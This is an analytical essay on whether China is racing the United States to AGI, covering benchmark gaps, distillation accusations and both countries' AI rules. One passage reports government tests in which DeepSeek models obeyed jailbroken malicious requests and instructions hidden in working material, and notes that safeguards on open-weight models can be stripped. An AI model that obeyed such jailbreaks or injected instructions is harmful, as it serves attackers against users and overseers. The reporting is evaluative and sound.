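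Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart, but he probably understates how common their ambition is. ChinaTalk quotes similar statements from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of the country's leading AI start-ups. Moonshot's chief executive called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Others disagree, including Robin Li of the search company Baidu, who said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. ChinaTalk concluded that it was a mistake to ask what "China" wanted, because founders, investors and officials wanted different things.

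Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raise a more serious objection. They agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but argue that it has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and is following several routes at once. Besides large language models, the state supports AI modelled on the brain, systems that link brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a robot or vehicle gets endless data from its surroundings.

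If CSET is right, some of the Skeptic's evidence against a Chinese race to AGI supports the opposite case. The Skeptic mocked the industry ministry for listing AGI alongside humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, but CSET sees these as other ways of reaching AGI. The robots that Chan counts as diffusion could also be AGI research.

However, the translation problem complicates CSET's argument. Luong took the explanation of 通用人工智能 from a 2022 CSET report, and under that explanation a state programme for "general AI" need not aim to match the human mind. CSET shows that Beijing funds varied research which some scientists hope will lead to AGI. That is well short of a race, which would also require urgency and a determination to reach AGI before the Americans.

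### What Chinese leaders and laboratories said in 2026

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Beijing had repeatedly shifted its balance between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong it thought its technology and economy were. Evidence about Beijing's aims can therefore go out of date quickly.

Xi's main public statement of the year was close to the diffusion account. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he promoted open-source technology and presented China as the champion of a new global AI order, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). This was a bid for influence over rules and users, much like the contest for market share in the AI Action Plan. Two months later, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) described Chinese officials as intent on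 widespread domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

In September Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This exchange does not show that China has a superintelligence programme.

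The most surprising statement came on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this risk. The wording is again ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

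ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that anyone who worries about AI destroying humanity must believe that extremely powerful AI is possible. By that reasoning, the Qiushi article suggests that at least some people near the top of the party now take that possibility seriously. It does not suggest that they want to build such AI first, and fear of losing control of it is a reason to hold back.

The Chinese laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. These remarks strengthen the Believer's case about companies. The case about the government has changed less, because nobody has produced the evidence of a centralised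 effort that ChinaTalk said it would find persuasive.

### How talk of a race can help to start one

Some critics of the race framing think it is dangerous as well as inaccurate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued this in a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him with approval and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors warned that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder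 for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

The industry was making this argument before the panic over R1. The day after Trump's inauguration, and six days before Nvidia's shares crashed, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, whose company stood to benefit, as Andreessen's firm did, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Its message to the president was "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

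Liu and Widder compared four bodies of text about DeepSeek from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles on the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each, they identified the dominant way of describing the same physical things, such as the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had used.

American officials described chips as a chokepoint that still let some supply through to China. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet described the controls as a failed blockade that had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's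 share price.

Liu and Widder use this to explain how race talk sustains itself. People cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later cite those measures as proof that there is a race. For example, American chip controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and officials took this as a reason for more controls. R1 could also have weakened the belief that progress depends on ever more computing power, but neither government gave up that belief.

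The study is good evidence that officials fitted R1 into stories they already believed. It also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because Xinhua celebrated R1 as putting China ahead of the United States. Chinese state media were also describing a race, although their story was more about national pride and technology than superintelligence.

A study of this kind cannot show what leaders intend, because state media publish what the party wants people to read, and users of Reddit and Zhihu have no part in setting policy. It also cannot easily separate the effect of race talk from other causes, since Washington might have restricted chips for military reasons anyway. Liu and Widder go too far when they deny that the race is a fact that commentators describe, since at least the gap between Chinese and American models can be measured.

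Each side's actions provide better evidence of provocation. Chan says American restrictions on Huawei and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and led it to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. These measures did speed up a Chinese crash programme in chips, though Beijing had been building its chip industry for decades.

Attitudes among Chinese engineers may be hardening too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu expected AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year, but wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the models anyway. He especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The American call for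 a Manhattan Project rests on the same reasoning, with the countries reversed. Zhang found that Chinese technologists online overwhelmingly supported Liu, and that many had come to see American AI companies as hostile to China.

### The risk of racing and the risk of waiting

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a theoretical reason why beliefs about a rival matter so much. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They think countries in this situation face a trust dilemma, in which each races only if it believes the other will. Each would rather that neither raced, because a race could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. People often describe the situation instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country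 does better by racing whatever the other does.

A country may decide to race even if it thinks its rival probably isn't racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 1. It should then race only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. But if being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −10, it should race once it puts the chance that the rival will race above one in thirteen. Governments that think the stakes are enormous will therefore race on weak evidence, and loud American talk of winning gives Beijing some evidence that the United States is racing.

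Many Americans do not want to wait for proof that China is racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly because a comfortable lead could give it time for safety work at the critical moment. A country that held back and misjudged its rival would not have that time. Rendall and colleagues answer that he takes for granted that China would not attack to stop the project and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They accept that China might yet feel compelled to race, which they see as a reason not to provoke it.

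Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side could verify. They think inspectors could verify it because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. CSET's account of China makes that doubtful. If the route to AGI runs through robots, factories and whole cities, an inspector would struggle to tell a programme to spread the use of AI from one to build AGI.

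## How close Chinese models are, and what restrains their developers

Talk of a race rests partly on the claims that Chinese models have caught up with American ones and that Chinese developers work without restraint. Both claims can be tested without knowing what Beijing wants. Evidence on both is plentiful, but much of it measures something narrower than the people who quote it suggest.

### Turning test scores into months

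Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at that level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and was never less than four. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

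This figure depends heavily on release dates. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then suddenly drops. Headlines written in the week of a Chinese release therefore report the gap at its smallest.

Two models also rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts have to choose which American model to count from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three options: the nearest American model above the Chinese one, the nearest one below it, or a smooth trend line. For example, R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 with a score of about 137, and o1, released that December with a score of 143. R1 was four months behind counting from o1-mini, one month behind counting from o1, and about three months behind using a straight line between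 the two.

By any of these methods, R1 was unusually close to the frontier but had not reached it. It also largely followed existing trends. Amodei's cost trend and the standard scaling formulas both roughly fit V3, so someone who had followed them could have expected a model of about this quality and price, though they could not have predicted which company would build it.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and an index of public models would not show a lead of that kind.

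### The estimates of spring 2026

In June 2026 Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead, which was close to Epoch's long-run average. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, put the gap at "roughly two to three months", down from 12 to 14 months. He did not explain how he calculated it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and explained its method. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading US models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind.

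CAISI's statistical model treats AI models like students and tasks like exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, then draws a trend line through each country's best models. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

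The individual results show why the two sets of benchmarks disagree.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44 | 78 |
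| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

V4 scored close to the best models on well-known tests where those models were already near the maximum, but far below them on tests that its developers could not have prepared for. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the results, but it chose its tests before seeing them and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA to check that it was running the model properly.

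The table also gives reason to distrust gaps expressed as percentages. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These figures can't be converted into months, because two models can be three points apart in school mathematics and 39 points apart in hacking.

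Even on a single index, the gap can look small in months and large in points. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months, or eight points on its index, behind the best closed ones. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Because American progress had come in jumps, a model could be only a few months behind and still trail by many points.

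### Kimi K3, the second shock

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the "commanding lead" was gone. On Arena, the voting site where R1 had done well, K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8.

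Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". But the ranking quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* still placed two American models ahead of Kimi K3.

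A week after the release, the British and American governments' testing institutes published a much less impressive result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and the best American models completed 28.5, though K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

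Both reactions had some basis. K3 was weeks behind on Arena, where voters judge whether they like an answer, but much further behind at building an attack on a browser, a long task with a definite result. The cyber tests were preliminary, though, and provide little evidence about its other abilities.

They also went out of date quickly. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its own example, Zhipu's model, implies a gap of about five months. More importantly, anyone can download that model and strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of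 computing.

Forecasts at the end of November were mixed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasised the number of strong Chinese developers, counting dozens against three American champions. CAISI had noticed this growing depth a year earlier. Having more strong developers makes China's position sturdier, because progress no longer depends on DeepSeek, but it does not put any one Chinese model in the lead.

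The best-documented measurements therefore show Chinese models trailing American ones closely, usually by several months but by less in some kinds of coding.

### Computing power, spending and price

People often use other measures, such as training compute, as substitutes for capability. In its March 2026 paper, USCC compared the largest training runs of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max (about 1.5 × 10²⁵). Epoch lists the same estimates and labels both "speculative".

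On Epoch's index, Grok 4 scored 147 and Qwen3-Max 145, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150, apparently with only about four times as much computing power as Qwen3-Max. The ratio of 33 is evidence that an American company could carry out a far larger training run than any known in China, but not that the resulting model was clearly better.

The USCC's spending figures also show a large American lead. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. The ratio is about nine to one, but a Bank of America estimate of up to $98 billion for China would reduce it to less than four to one. Much of the money goes on data centres that will train and run later models, so spending is a better guide to the future gap than to the present one.

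China seems to have the advantage on price. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. If the two models were equally capable, Moonshot was less than seven weeks behind OpenAI. On Epoch's index, however, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5.2 scored 154. By that measure, Kimi was slightly weaker than GPT-5, which was nearly six months older.

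The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. When CAISI compared the full cost of completing tasks, V4 was cheaper than the similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A low price also doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run. The House committee says leading Chinese developers are running at a heavy loss, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. Customers benefit from the low price either way, which matters a great deal in a contest for market share.

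### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, among others (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). They said the companies had disguised their requests, broken the terms of use and shared premium subscriptions across teams, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

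The House Homeland Security Committee went further in the report it published with the House's China committee in November, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The investigators had asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain why American businesses buy Chinese models, but not how Chinese laboratories train them. The committees relied for that on federal investigations, classified briefings and American developers, which compete with the laboratories accused.

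China's foreign ministry called the September accusations smears. Its commerce ministry replied more substantially. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. Graylin agrees that most laboratories use distillation. He also doubts that copying can explain most Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

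Distillation may well be a neutral technique, but that does not answer the charge of using false accounts to get round a ban. Graylin's point about papers does not rule out large-scale copying, since a laboratory can do original research and also distil. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of outputs from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

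The second view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek's savings on V3 came partly from a design it published, which other engineers could check. But distillation probably helps Chinese companies stay close, and The Decoder suggested that it might explain K3's weakness at hacking. American companies block much of the help with hacking that their public products could give, so a copier would have fewer good examples to learn from. If distillation matters this much, Chinese developers need American models to copy, and a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap.

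### What Chinese rules restrain

When Sacks wrote "Obviously not", China had been regulating its AI companies for more than a year. Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

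A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national one, describes the assessment. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It must also answer nearly all of a third set, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

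Most of the 31 risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. The standard also tells companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers. A Chinese safety framework updated in September 2025 discusses loss of human control at greater length, but it is only guidance. The binding rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without the assessment.

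Tests of Chinese models fit this picture of strict political control and weak protection against misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when they were worded with a common jailbreak to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models censored their answers and repeated misleading Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones. Ten months later, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks for the British and American testers.

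### American rules and the talks with Beijing

Biden's order had covered the dangers that Chinese law mostly doesn't address. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, but notes that it never required any particular test. By the estimates above, Grok 4 would have crossed the threshold and Qwen3-Max would not.

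Sacks was therefore wrong that China left its developers alone, though he could have argued more plausibly that China had no equivalent of this particular order. Chinese companies also face a check before they launch a public service, which weakens his later argument that an American approval process would disadvantage only American companies.

No binding federal rule has replaced the order, and Trump's model-sharing scheme is voluntary. Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for reports. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. China controls the launch of public services more tightly, but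 these states require more of developers on catastrophic risks.

The two governments have made less progress on limits they might share. They discussed distillation in July 2026, when Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. In September, weeks after the American accusations and the Chinese threat of countermeasures, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety and planned to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in November. The agreement is some evidence that both leaders see a shared danger, but the channel does not oblige either country to test a model, delay its release or let the other inspect it.
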